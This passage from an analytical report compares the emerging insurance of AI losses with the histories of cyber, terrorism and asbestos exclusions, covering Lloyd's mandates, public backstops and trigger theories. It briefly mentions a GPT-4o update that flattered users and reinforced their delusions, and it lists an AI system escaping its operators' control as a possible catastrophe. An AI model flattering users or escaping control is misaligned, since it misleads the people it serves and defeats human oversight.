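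The PCS figures also help explain why insurers had waited. For eighteen years they had paid little for cyberattacks, even those that did great economic damage. PCS listed twelve cyber events since 1999 that each cost the economy at least $500 million, including the Mydoom worm of 2004, at $38 billion. Only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, produced direct insured losses that mattered to the industry. WannaCry, which came a few weeks before NotPetya, cost the economy about $4 billion but insurers only $50–60 million. NotPetya hit large companies whose property policies paid for lost income.

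Even after NotPetya, insurers moved slowly. The PRA surveyed them in May 2018 and sent out the findings in January 2019, in another letter titled *Cyber underwriting risk* (2019). In property, marine, aviation and transport insurance, their estimates of silent exposure ranged from nothing to the full policy limits. Some thought a cyber event could cost as much as a major US natural catastrophe. Yet insurers had focused mostly on the cyber policies they sold deliberately. They blamed their slow progress elsewhere on difficult market conditions, pressure from brokers and a lack of data. The PRA welcomed some firms' announcements that they were dealing with silent cyber and told insurers to produce action plans with dates by the middle of 2019.

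### Lloyd's makes insurers choose

On 4 July 2019 Lloyd's (2019) issued a bulletin, citing the PRA's January letter, that required underwriters to change any policy that neither excluded nor affirmed cyber cover. The bulletin classed such policies as "non-affirmative". If local law prevented a change of wording, the syndicate had to assume that the policy covered cyber when it calculated its exposure.

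Lloyd's applied the rule from 1 January 2020 to insurance of the customer's own property, in classes ranging from power stations to fine art, yachts and thoroughbred horses. Liability insurance and reinsurance treaties followed in two phases during 2020 and 2021. With terrorism, reinsurance had come before direct property insurance.

The LMA published four model clauses on 13 November 2019, seven weeks before the first deadline, in a bulletin titled *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019). For property policies, LMA 5401 is an exclusion, while LMA 5400 excludes most cyber losses but keeps cover for a fire or explosion that follows an accidental computer failure. For marine policies, LMA 5402 is an exclusion, while LMA 5403 repeats the core of CL 380 and adds that computer use not meant to do harm does not affect the rest of the cover (*Marine Cyber Endorsement*). Lloyd's had asked for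 clarity, which the drafters could provide by either granting or excluding cover, but all four clauses exclude malicious attacks, whether on a factory or a ship.

Work on silent cyber continued after the Lloyd's phases. On 12 January 2022 the PRA was still warning insurers to consider their silent cyber exposure, according to Insurance Post's *PRA flags climate change and silent cyber in Dear CEO letter*. The LMA's *Marine Cargo Cyber Exclusion with Physical Theft Confirmation Endorsement* (2025) adds wording on stolen cargo to a clause that still uses CL 380's phrase about inflicting harm, which London's marine insurers first adopted twenty-two years earlier.

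### The cyber market writes its own exclusions

When insurers moved cyber risk into its own policies, they had to decide what those policies would exclude. The dispute over Merck's NotPetya losses made that decision urgent, although Merck had claimed under its property insurance. Its insurers attributed the attack to the Russian military, acting against Ukraine, and refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government.

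In December 2021 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion applied only to "traditional" warfare. Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the court got it wrong because "traditional" does not appear in the exclusion and the judge ignored the word "hostile". But the judge could read the exclusion narrowly because insurers had left it unchanged while state-backed cyberattacks became common. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024 before the state's highest court could hear the case.

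Cyber insurers had already begun rewriting their war exclusions when the New Jersey court ruled. The LMA published its cyber war clauses shortly before the decision, on 25 November 2021. JD Supra reported that on 16 August 2022 Lloyd's made such exclusions compulsory for cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023. A compliant clause must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must also make clear whether the policy covers computers outside the affected country and how the parties will decide which state was responsible, according to the slides for *Nation State backed attacks* (2022), which Lloyd's presented to a US government advisory committee.

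Underwriters then wrote so many variations that Lloyd's sorted them into seven types, described in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). The strictest clauses exclude every state-backed attack, and others keep some cover for losses outside the country under attack. From July 2024 syndicates could no longer sell cyber insurance without an approved clause. From January 2025 they could cover cyberattacks in a conventional war only through a clear and separate grant of cover. Lloyd's had earlier treated cyber risk in property insurance in much the same way.

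### How the forecast compares with the history

The cyber market is large enough to make the forecast plausible. In June 2026, Insurance Insider put worldwide premium at more than $15 billion. Abraham and Sharkey give $16.6 billion "in the U.S. alone", but that is probably a worldwide total. According to Woods and Wolff, Chubb's $605 million of premium in 2022 was 8.6% of the American market, which implies a market of about $7 billion. The American market would have had to more than double in four years to reach $16.6 billion.

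With cyber insurance, about twenty-four years passed between the first standalone policies and the last of the Lloyd's phases. On the evidence so far, Lyons is right that AI is moving faster. ISO's data-breach exclusion came about seventeen years after the first cyber policies, while its generative AI exclusions came eight years after Munich Re began selling AI performance cover. But with cyber, getting insurers in every line to decide whether they covered the risk took much longer than drafting an exclusion, and AI has barely begun that stage. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Romanosky, who had studied the early cyber policies, and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND found in September 2026 that most insurers had taken no position on AI. They identified the silent insurers by elimination, so some may have privately decided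 to pay AI claims.

Nor did the market complete the sequence on its own. The main steps differed in how far they bound insurers:

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Did it bind insurers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | London marine insurers | Drafted CL 380 | No |
| May 2014 | ISO | Issued data-breach exclusions | No |
| July 2017 | PRA | Expected insurers to reduce silent exposure | Yes, but they could choose the method |
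| July 2019 | Lloyd's | Required policies to exclude or affirm cyber | Yes, at Lloyd's |
| November 2019 | LMA | Published LMA 5400 to 5403 | No |
| August 2022 | Lloyd's | Required exclusions for major state-backed attacks | Yes, at Lloyd's |

CL 380 had been available for more than a decade when the PRA found that few insurers outside marine and energy excluded cyber. Lloyd's, which oversees its market but is not a state regulator, brought about the broad change. Some insurers had begun to act before the 2019 bulletin, so others might have followed without it, though the excuses insurers gave the PRA suggest that this would have taken longer. Nobody had reported a similar Lloyd's rule for AI by June 2026. AI has had no single event like NotPetya, but that may matter less than people in the market suppose, because the PRA had begun its work before NotPetya and the delay continued for two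 years afterward.

It is harder to tell whether exclusions created the demand for cyber insurance. Woods and Wolff's figures imply that the American market grew from about $2 billion in 2018 to $7 billion in 2022, just as the Lloyd's rules were taking effect. But ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, was spreading in the same years. AIG's cyber claims costs rose from 36% of premiums in 2018 to 131% in 2021, and insurers raised prices sharply. Some of the growth therefore came from higher prices for existing cover, and some from customers who feared ransomware and would have bought a policy even without the exclusions.

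The early years of the cyber insurance market best support Abraham and Sharkey's optimism. Insurers started selling cyber cover with almost no data, made money and improved the product as they went. The difficulty of pricing AI is therefore not enough to show that it is uninsurable, since the same difficulty didn't stop Sagalow. But the early insurers were also lucky that ransomware did not become their largest source of losses until about 2018, when they had two decades of experience. They could also ask customers to install security measures that reduced losses.

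AI insurers may not be able to borrow those measures. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, examined 357 AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She found that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92% (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). A login check can confirm who is using an AI system but not whether its answer is right. Her sample includes only publicly reported incidents, and she has a commercial interest in showing that insurers need new evidence. Still, her finding is a reason to expect that AI insurers will need years to learn which precautions work.

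A separate market may also replace only part of the cover that an exclusion removes. After the retailer Target suffered a data breach in 2013 with only $100 million of cyber insurance, insurers cut back, and by 2014 a large company could often buy no more than about $250 million of cover from all insurers combined, according to Woods and Wolff. Merck's NotPetya losses included about $250 million under cover that named cyber and $1.75 billion of silent losses. If its property policies had effectively excluded cyberattacks, Merck would have had insurance for about an eighth of the total. This gap may never affect a small firm with a $2 million claim, but today's standalone AI policies stop at $50 million, so a large company whose general liability insurer excludes AI could lose far more cover than it can buy back.

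The forecast also assumes that insurers can separate AI losses from other losses as they did with cyber, which some of Insurance Insider's sources doubt. Even in cyber, insurers still refuse to cover losses that would hit most of their customers at once. When the PRA surveyed insurers in 2018, their stress tests suggested that a single cyber event could cost several times a year's cyber premiums before reinsurance. Later exclusions for state-backed attacks removed one possible cause of such an event from cover. AI cover already has the same gap for losses from the failure of a widely used model.

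## The view that AI will need a public backstop, as terrorism did

Forecasters who expect AI insurance to follow the path of terrorism insurance think that even a mature private market will not cover the largest AI losses. They argue that insurers can cover a chatbot's wrong answer or a faulty drawing because such losses come one at a time. But they expect insurers to keep excluding single failures that hit thousands of customers at once until the government provides a public backstop, which means it bears losses above a set level.

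*Underwriting the Agent Economy* forecasts limited private cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and "virtually none" for anything larger. Its example of a smaller catastrophe is the 2024 outage at CrowdStrike, a security software firm whose faulty update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Larger ones include a biological attack planned with AI's help and an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The $50 billion threshold is a judgment rather than a calculation, and elsewhere the paper describes private insurers as under strain from losses in the low tens of billions.

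Many of its contributors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI policies, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. These companies would gain from a bigger market, and those that sell policies would also gain if the government took on the worst losses. The paper also has contributors from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it states that not all contributors endorse every claim.

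Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss, reach a similar view of failures in a shared AI model, but their work is not independent of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They build on remarks made to the *Financial Times* by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one customer but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

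### When customers share a model

Accumulation risk is high because businesses rely on so few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses deploy, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on.

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which hit many customers at once. Leung and colleagues argue that a shared AI model is harder to insure because nothing outside it sets off the loss and nothing like wind speed indicates its severity. The cause might be an update that makes the model unreliable on one class of question, or a regulator's order to withdraw it. The number of customers who could claim also keeps growing.

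Small versions of the problem have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A new model can also raise risks without any fault. Anthropic's Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system, which may have made hacking more dangerous for cyber policyholders who had never bought an AI product.

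*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also gives reasons to expect that one failure would not hit every customer. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most firms that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so claims from a hidden fault have less time to build up. The 80% market share therefore overstates how many customers one failure would hit, and so far no such failure has caused a major loss.

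Insurers would struggle to write terms more precise than today's low limits and broad exclusions because, according to the paper, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same provider. To estimate its exposure to a bomb, an insurer can at least count the buildings it covers on one street.

### Free cover until September 2001

Standard American commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001, as Hemenway (2026) recalled on the anniversary of the attacks in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Congress's investigative agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the cover as a normal feature of insurance contracts in *Terrorism Insurance* (2001). GAO's fullest account of what happened next is Hillman (2002), also titled *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony that a GAO director gave to a House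 subcommittee on 27 February 2002. The cover was in effect a silent exposure, because insurers had thought the risk so low, according to Hillman, that they did not price it separately from the rest of a business policy.

By early 2002, estimates put insurers' losses from the World Trade Center attacks at about $50 billion, and Hillman expected reinsurers to pay two-thirds of it. Private insurers could therefore absorb a single loss of that size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private AI cover to run out at roughly the same figure, though a dollar was worth much more in 2002 than it is now. But insurers were reluctant to take the same risk again. They told GAO that they had too little experience of major attacks to set a sound price, and that the possible losses were too large to guess.

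### The January 2002 renewals

Reinsurers were the first to exclude terrorism because state regulators did not have to approve their wording and a large share of their treaties expired at the start of January. Industry sources told GAO that by late February, little new reinsurance covered terrorism except for customers in places that seemed unlikely targets.

Primary insurers had to wait for their policies to renew and for most states to approve the new wording. They also generally had to give customers 30 to 60 days' notice of a major change. Some regulators told GAO that the loss of reinsurance would not generally justify changing a policy before it expired.

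Here is an example, with invented figures, of what could happen to an insurer whose reinsurers exclude terrorism before it does. Suppose it has $500 million of capital and has sold policies with combined limits of $200 million on one city block. Reinsurers have agreed to pay $180 million of that, so an attack that destroys the block would cost the insurer $20 million, or 4% of its capital. On 1 January the reinsurance treaty renews with a terrorism exclusion. The same attack would now cost the insurer the whole $200 million, or 40% of its capital, even though it has sold no new policies. If its customers' policies expire evenly through the year and it excludes terrorism at each renewal, the attack would still cost it $100 million, or 20%, at the start of July.

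The same calculation applies to AI if a hundred customers with $2 million limits all rely on one model and the reinsurer excludes the model's failure.

ISO began drafting terrorism exclusions in October 2001. It filed them in every state and let insurers that were not its clients use them free of charge. Regulators objected to the original version, which excluded terrorism losses of any size. Once it was clear that Congress would not act that year, the state regulators' association helped ISO and the states agree on a narrower exclusion.

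Under the revised wording, insurers still paid if an attack caused $25 million or less of insured damage in total. Above that they paid nothing, not even the first $25 million. In liability policies, an attack that killed or seriously injured 50 or more people also triggered the exclusion. Attacks within 72 hours of each other counted as one if they seemed coordinated. An attack with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons could trigger the exclusion whatever its size.

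By 22 February 2002, 45 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had approved the terrorism exclusion wording. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which together made up more than 35% of the American commercial insurance market, had rejected it or were still considering it. Regulators who approved it said they mainly wanted to keep insurers solvent. A $25 million loss would have threatened 886 companies, about 44% of those selling commercial policies. One regulator in the holdout states feared that the definition of terrorism was broad enough to include vandalism, and another pointed out that a minor incident in a city centre could exceed the threshold.

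If a state approved the exclusion, the insurer in the illustration would end the year facing a loss of at most $25 million, or 5% of its capital, from an attack on the block. If the state refused, the insurer could still lose 40% of its capital unless it stopped insuring some of the buildings. The 5% figure is too low for many states, because about 30 had laws requiring insurers to pay for fire whatever its cause, and fire did much of the damage at the World Trade Center. Almost no state let workers' compensation insurers exclude terrorism.

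### Blocked loans and stalled buildings

Mortgage lenders usually require borrowers to insure a building against all risks, so a terrorism exclusion could put the owner in breach of the loan. Hillman collected accounts from owners, brokers and lenders, most of whom would speak only anonymously:

| Customer | Cover before the attacks | Offers afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of prominent offices in several cities | $1 billion, including terrorism | $25 million of separate terrorism cover |
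| Owner of ordinary New York offices | $500 million | $100 million, including terrorism, at twice the old price |
| East Coast developer | $300 million per property for $1 million a year | The same for $5 million without terrorism, plus $75 million of terrorism cover for $1.125 million |
| Owner of an East Coast office building | $80 million for $60,000, including terrorism | Far less than its lender required, for $800,000 |

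An East Coast developer had loans from more than 30 lenders and expected to be in technical default on them when its old policy expired. A New York contractor could not borrow to build a 30-storey apartment block, which would typically employ 500 construction workers. The lender to a Midwestern shopping mall bought a $100 million terrorism policy itself and billed the owners $750,000. The owners obtained a temporary court order so that they did not have to pay.

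These accounts show how the damage happened but not its extent. GAO could not check each one, and Hillman told Congress that the cases did not support definitive conclusions about the wider economy. Insurance Journal (2026) makes the stronger claim that the exclusions put construction projects on hold because financiers required the cover. In September 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby that wanted federal help, published a survey showing more than $15 billion of stalled or cancelled projects.

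Some industry observers disagreed and told GAO that they expected private insurers to return if the government left them alone, though nobody knew how fast. There was some evidence for this. Insurers were already selling separate terrorism policies, and one buyer received a quote for the full $300 million of cover that his lender wanted. The quote was $6 million a year for a building that earned $75 million in rent, and he had budgeted $750,000 for all its insurance, so he dropped the deal. Prices that high tend to attract new sellers, but the government stepped in before anyone could see how far prices would fall.

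The economist Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues later tracked share prices as Congress moved toward a backstop. Prices mostly fell in the industries that should have benefited, including banking, construction and real estate. One explanation they suggested was that the law got in the way of better private solutions. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the exclusions had been harmless, but it makes the benefits of the backstop hard to take for granted.

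*Underwriting the Agent Economy* relies heavily on this period. It warns that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw. But in its account of 2001, it attributes most of the roughly $150 billion loss to consumer fear, and it does not estimate the harm caused by the lack of insurance.

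### What the 2002 Act did to the exclusions

The House of Representatives passed a terrorism insurance bill before the January renewals, but the House and Senate did not agree on one until the following autumn. President George W. Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on 26 November 2002. It voided existing terrorism exclusions in commercial policies to the extent that they excluded losses the new programme covered, and it required insurers to offer that cover to their commercial customers. An insurer could reinstate the exclusion if the customer agreed in writing or did not pay the extra premium.

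Most customers did not buy terrorism cover at first. The broker Marsh found that 27% of its clients bought it in 2003, 49% in 2004 and 58% in 2005, and the share stayed near 60% for most of the next decade. Marsh is a large broker, so the figures may not describe small firms. Even so, many businesses that could have bought the cover evidently thought the risk too small or the price too high.

Insurers now bear more of the risk than they did when the programme began. In 2003 an insurer paid losses up to 7% of its previous year's premiums in the lines that the Act covers, and the government paid 90% of the rest. Today the insurer's deductible is 20% of those premiums and the government pays 80% of losses above it, provided that the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. The programme covers insured losses of up to $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums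 and $500 million of losses from an attack would pay the first $200 million and $60 million of the remaining $300 million, and the Treasury would pay the other $240 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policies.

Insurers kept their terrorism exclusions ready to use during the Act's first twelve years, much as AIG says it is doing with AI exclusions now. When the Act lapsed at the end of December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically and without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, a release from Senator Crapo's office. The release says that terrorism cover became effectively unavailable in commercial policies nationwide, which is probably an exaggeration, since workers' compensation insurers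 could not exclude it. Congress renewed the Act within two weeks.

Congress has renewed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act four times, and it is due to expire on 31 December 2027 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for seven years and, from 2029, to raise the smallest loss that can qualify as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills set different thresholds, which Congress still had to reconcile at the end of September (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

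### Britain's Pool Re

Britain had gone through a similar withdrawal nine years earlier. In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. Reinsurers pulled back from covering terrorism, and British insurers prepared to exclude it from commercial property policies. The government and the industry responded in 1993 with Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Members pay premiums into the pool and keep a share of each loss. The pool covers the rest, and the Treasury guarantees any shortfall.

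The British pool therefore builds up money before an attack, while the American programme raises it afterward. Pool Re never drew on the guarantee in its first thirty years. In both countries, though, the state agreed to help only after a large attack had occurred and reinsurers had withdrawn.

### Proposals for AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments agree to an AI backstop before a disaster. Ordinary insurers would pay first. The next layer would be a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI developers would own and use to cover one another, with some help from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The government would pay only for losses above those layers, an arrangement that borrows from nuclear liability.

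The main argument for acting early is that governments already bear this risk, because a state cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. If it commits to a backstop beforehand, it can demand something in return, such as premiums, security standards or more openness from AI developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

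Critics of backstops worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. The paper concedes the point about terrorism, calling the American programme a straight subsidy and citing evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. For AI, it proposes that private firms cover the lower layers of losses, which would help only if those layers were large enough to make the firms more careful.

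Leung and colleagues list six remedies for the failure of a shared AI model in the order they expect them to appear, and a government backstop comes last. First, they expect AI providers to promise to compensate customers for some claims, and then customers to spread their work over several providers. Industry mutuals, reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds follow. The backstop has the greatest capacity for extreme losses, but they think it also creates the most moral hazard, and no AI event has yet forced governments and insurers to negotiate one.

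A smaller step would use the existing programme. Each year the Treasury's insurance office asks insurers to model an imaginary terrorist attack, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests making one of those attacks AI-enabled. However, the 2002 Act covers only attacks that the government certifies as terrorism, so it would not cover an accident such as a faulty update at an AI company.

### The missing shock

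The terrorism exclusions followed a loss that brought reinsurers tens of billions of dollars in claims in the months before the January renewals. No AI event has produced insured losses near that scale, so the theory that exclusion waves follow a sudden loss of insurers' capital fits terrorism much better than AI. Insurers have begun excluding AI anyway, but apparently without the pressure from reinsurers that they faced in 2002.

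The lack of a shock most weakens the part of the forecast that depends on government action. Congress took more than fourteen months to pass the 2002 Act, even after the attacks and with lenders and property owners pressing for it. AI has no equivalent of the mortgage lender yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects companies to stop buying AI systems if they can't insure them, and cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed adoption because of possible errors. But it also reports that business spending on advanced AI rose more than 300% in 2025, when insurers had already begun to file exclusions. That growth doesn't show whether companies will keep buying AI they can't insure, because more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in March 2026 and most customers had not yet lost cover.

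It would also be hard to tell when an AI catastrophe had happened. A destroyed building has an address and a date, but an unreliable model might cause thousands of small losses over several months. To apply an exclusion for the model provider's failure, an insurer would need to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in software that the customer had built around it. That might mean rerunning the same requests on the model alone, which would require records that many customers don't keep. A government would need a rule for settling the same question before it could promise to pay.

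AI could still need a public backstop more than terrorism did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A serious AI failure could therefore reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived, leaving even insurers that had excluded AI with less capital.

Leung and colleagues would conclude that the danger of many claims at once was smaller than underwriters believe if an AI provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The closest case so far is the CrowdStrike outage, although the faulty product was not an AI model. It disrupted businesses around the world on the same day, and insurers did not respond with anything like the terrorism exclusions of January 2002.

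## The view that exclusions will come too late, as with asbestos

Forecasters who compare AI to asbestos worry more about losses that build up slowly under liability policies insurers have already sold than about a sudden catastrophe. They expect that by the time claims lead insurers to use their exclusions, many of the policies that cover the losses will have expired, so the exclusions will protect insurers only from harm in later years.

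Few people have made this forecast under their own names. Insurance Insider came closest in June 2026, when its unnamed sources said they expected silent AI exposure to surface gradually, without an event like the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Liability claims arrive late, and there was still little data on AI claims. The article warned that AI claims will fall on policies from years in which insurers are already paying more than they expected, partly because investors now finance lawsuits.

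Among named commentators, Kenneth Abraham, a law professor at the University of Virginia, comes closest to holding this view. In *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* (2021), he argued that claims over slow, hidden harm had transformed injury law and insurance law, and that "many new technologies" might put courts through something similar. He did not name AI, and five years later, writing with Sharkey, he was optimistic about insuring AI liability.

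### Fifty years of warnings

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that builders and shipyards used widely as insulation. People who breathe in its fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the ruling that opened the way to mass lawsuits, recounts that a doctor in England described asbestosis in 1924 in someone who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos textiles, and that doctors universally accepted the danger by the mid-1930s.

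Asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear, which made early evidence easy to misread. Investigators who surveyed insulation workers in US Navy shipyards in 1945 found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, so most would not yet have shown the disease. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union in and around New York. They found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience.

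Some insurers had seen warnings. The proceedings of the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) include a paper on the health of asbestos workers. In 1964 a doctor who examined Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, for an insurance policy told him that his lung X-rays were cloudy, that his work might be the cause, and that he should avoid asbestos dust. The underwriters who priced manufacturers' liability policies may never have seen this kind of evidence. They also had less reason to look for it, because workers did not begin winning significant cases against manufacturers until the 1970s.

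Borel had worked with asbestos insulation since 1936. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969 and mesothelioma a year later, and he died before his case against the manufacturers came to trial. The jury set damages at $79,436. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict under strict liability, which does not require proof that a manufacturer was careless. It held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, test its products and warn users of foreseeable dangers. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused Borel's illness, so each of the six remaining defendants was liable for all the unpaid damages.

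The award was small, but the reasoning applied to thousands of other workers. Forty-Eight Insulations, another manufacturer, faced 251 asbestos suits when a trial court ruled on its insurance in 1978. It faced more than 800 by the end of that year and over 1,370 by the summer of 1979.

### Which policy years had to pay

The standard general liability policy covered bodily injury that "occurs during the policy period". Asbestosis has no particular date of injury, unlike a slip on a wet floor, which happens on one day and so falls under only one year's policy, as Mondaq points out.

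Forty-Eight had apparently insured itself until 1955 and then bought cover from five insurers in turn. The first, the Insurance Company of North America, covered it for seventeen years. That company and three of the others argued that injury occurred when the disease became apparent, so only the insurer at that time should pay. Forty-Eight and the fifth insurer, Travelers, argued that injury occurred as workers breathed in the fibres, because each deposit scarred the lung. Under this exposure theory, the insurers from all the years of exposure had to pay. Some of the insurers that rejected the theory had accepted it at first.

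In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the Sixth Circuit ruled that exposure to asbestos triggered coverage. Doctors agreed that tissue damage began soon after the first fibres entered the lung, and the governing state laws required judges to resolve ambiguous policy wording in the customer's favour. The court could have held a hearing on when each worker's lungs were overwhelmed, but neither side wanted to pay for thousands of hearings.

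The judges also saw that the insurers' theory, under which only the policy in force at diagnosis had to pay, would make the cover worthless. By the time workers fell ill, a manufacturer would probably be unable to buy insurance for asbestos. Under that theory, an insurer could have avoided paying for fibres that workers breathed in the 1950s by adding an exclusion before they became ill. Asbestos exclusions came too late largely because most courts did not accept the theory.

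Courts disagreed about which policies covered asbestos claims. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a case involving the manufacturer Keene, that every policy in force from first exposure until the disease appeared had to cover the claim, a rule lawyers call the continuous trigger. A year later the federal appeals court in Boston ruled, in a case involving Eagle-Picher, another manufacturer, that coverage depended on when the disease became apparent. Lathrop GPM's *Environmental Insurance* (2024) lists five theories of which policies are triggered by a loss that develops slowly. Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine, attributes such rulings to the standard policy, which did not clearly state when a loss occurred.

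### How old policies add up

Suppose a manufacturer bought a $10 million occurrence policy every year from 1976 to 1985, and its insurers excluded asbestos from 1986 onward. The ten old policies provide $100 million of cover in total. Workers breathed in fibres from the company's products between 1976 and 1980, fell ill in 1995 and won $100 million. What the insurers owe depends on the court's approach:

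| Approach | Policies that respond | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Disease becomes apparent | 1995 only, which excludes asbestos | Nothing |
| Exposure | 1976 to 1980 | $50 million |
| Continuous trigger, "all sums" | 1976 to 1985 | $100 million |
| Continuous trigger, "pro rata" | 1976 to 1985, each for a twentieth of the loss | $50 million |

The last two rows use the same trigger but divide the loss differently. Under the "all sums" approach, the customer can recover in full from any triggered insurer, up to the policy's limit, and then turn to the next. Under "pro rata", each insurer pays only the share for its own years, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance customers. In the example, the injury runs for twenty years, so under pro rata the manufacturer bears the half of the loss that falls on the ten years with exclusions. Pro rata is also the default in the American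 Law Institute's summary of liability insurance law, according to The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies*. Courts often consult the Institute's summaries but don't have to follow them.

An exclusion in the 1986 policy cannot reduce the $100 million limit on the older policies. Under pro rata allocation, it still saves insurers $50 million that the later policies would otherwise have paid. But where courts use "all sums" allocation, it saves them nothing on this loss.

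Insurers began adding standard asbestos exclusions to general liability policies in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after *Borel* and after the first federal workplace and environmental rules on asbestos. By then they had sold occurrence policies to asbestos manufacturers for some thirty years, and they could not withdraw that cover.

### The cost of the old policies

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people in the United States had claimed for asbestos injuries, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, according to Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a summary of their research for RAND. Claimants kept 42 cents of each dollar, defence costs took 31 cents, and claimants' lawyers and other expenses took the rest. At least 73 companies that faced large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004.

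Most asbestos claims came after insurers had begun adding exclusions. According to RAND's full report, just over 20,000 people had sued by the early 1980s, so about 97% of the claimants counted through 2002 came later. RAND's researchers concluded that new claims surged around 2000 because more people had learned about the injuries and their legal rights, probably from the internet and lawyers' advertisements. An unexpected rise in illness did not cause the surge, since the researchers found that an early forecast of mesothelioma cases was close to later cancer records. By the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants could still go about their daily lives normally.

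As manufacturers went bankrupt, claimants' lawyers pursued companies with weaker connections to asbestos. By 2002 they had named at least 8,400 organisations as defendants, in 75 of 83 industry categories. The main defendant in *Porter v. American Optical Corp* had supplied respirators to a worker who died of asbestosis, and the worker's family also sued three of the supplier's insurers. An insurer that had excluded asbestos only for manufacturers in 1975 would still have paid asbestos claims for many customers that it had no reason to suspect would face them.

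The expected cost of asbestos to US insurers has kept rising. In December 2012 AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, raised its estimate of their total asbestos losses by $10 billion to $85 billion, according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012). By December 2025 the estimate was $100 billion, according to AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*. That figure isn't directly comparable with RAND's $70 billion, which includes what defendants paid themselves and stops in 2002. In 2024 insurers recorded another $1.5 billion in asbestos losses, 37.3% more than the year before, and paid $1.8 billion in claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025).

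Risk & Insurance names Travelers, Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Chubb as contributors to the 2024 rise. Travelers, Liberty Mutual and Chubb have filed AI exclusions, as has Berkshire Hathaway, which holds the largest share of the industry's reserves for asbestos and environmental claims. Long experience with asbestos claims may have made these insurers quicker to act on AI. But they are also among the biggest sellers of American business insurance, so they would probably have large asbestos liabilities and AI exclusions even if the two were unrelated.

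### An early exclusion that failed

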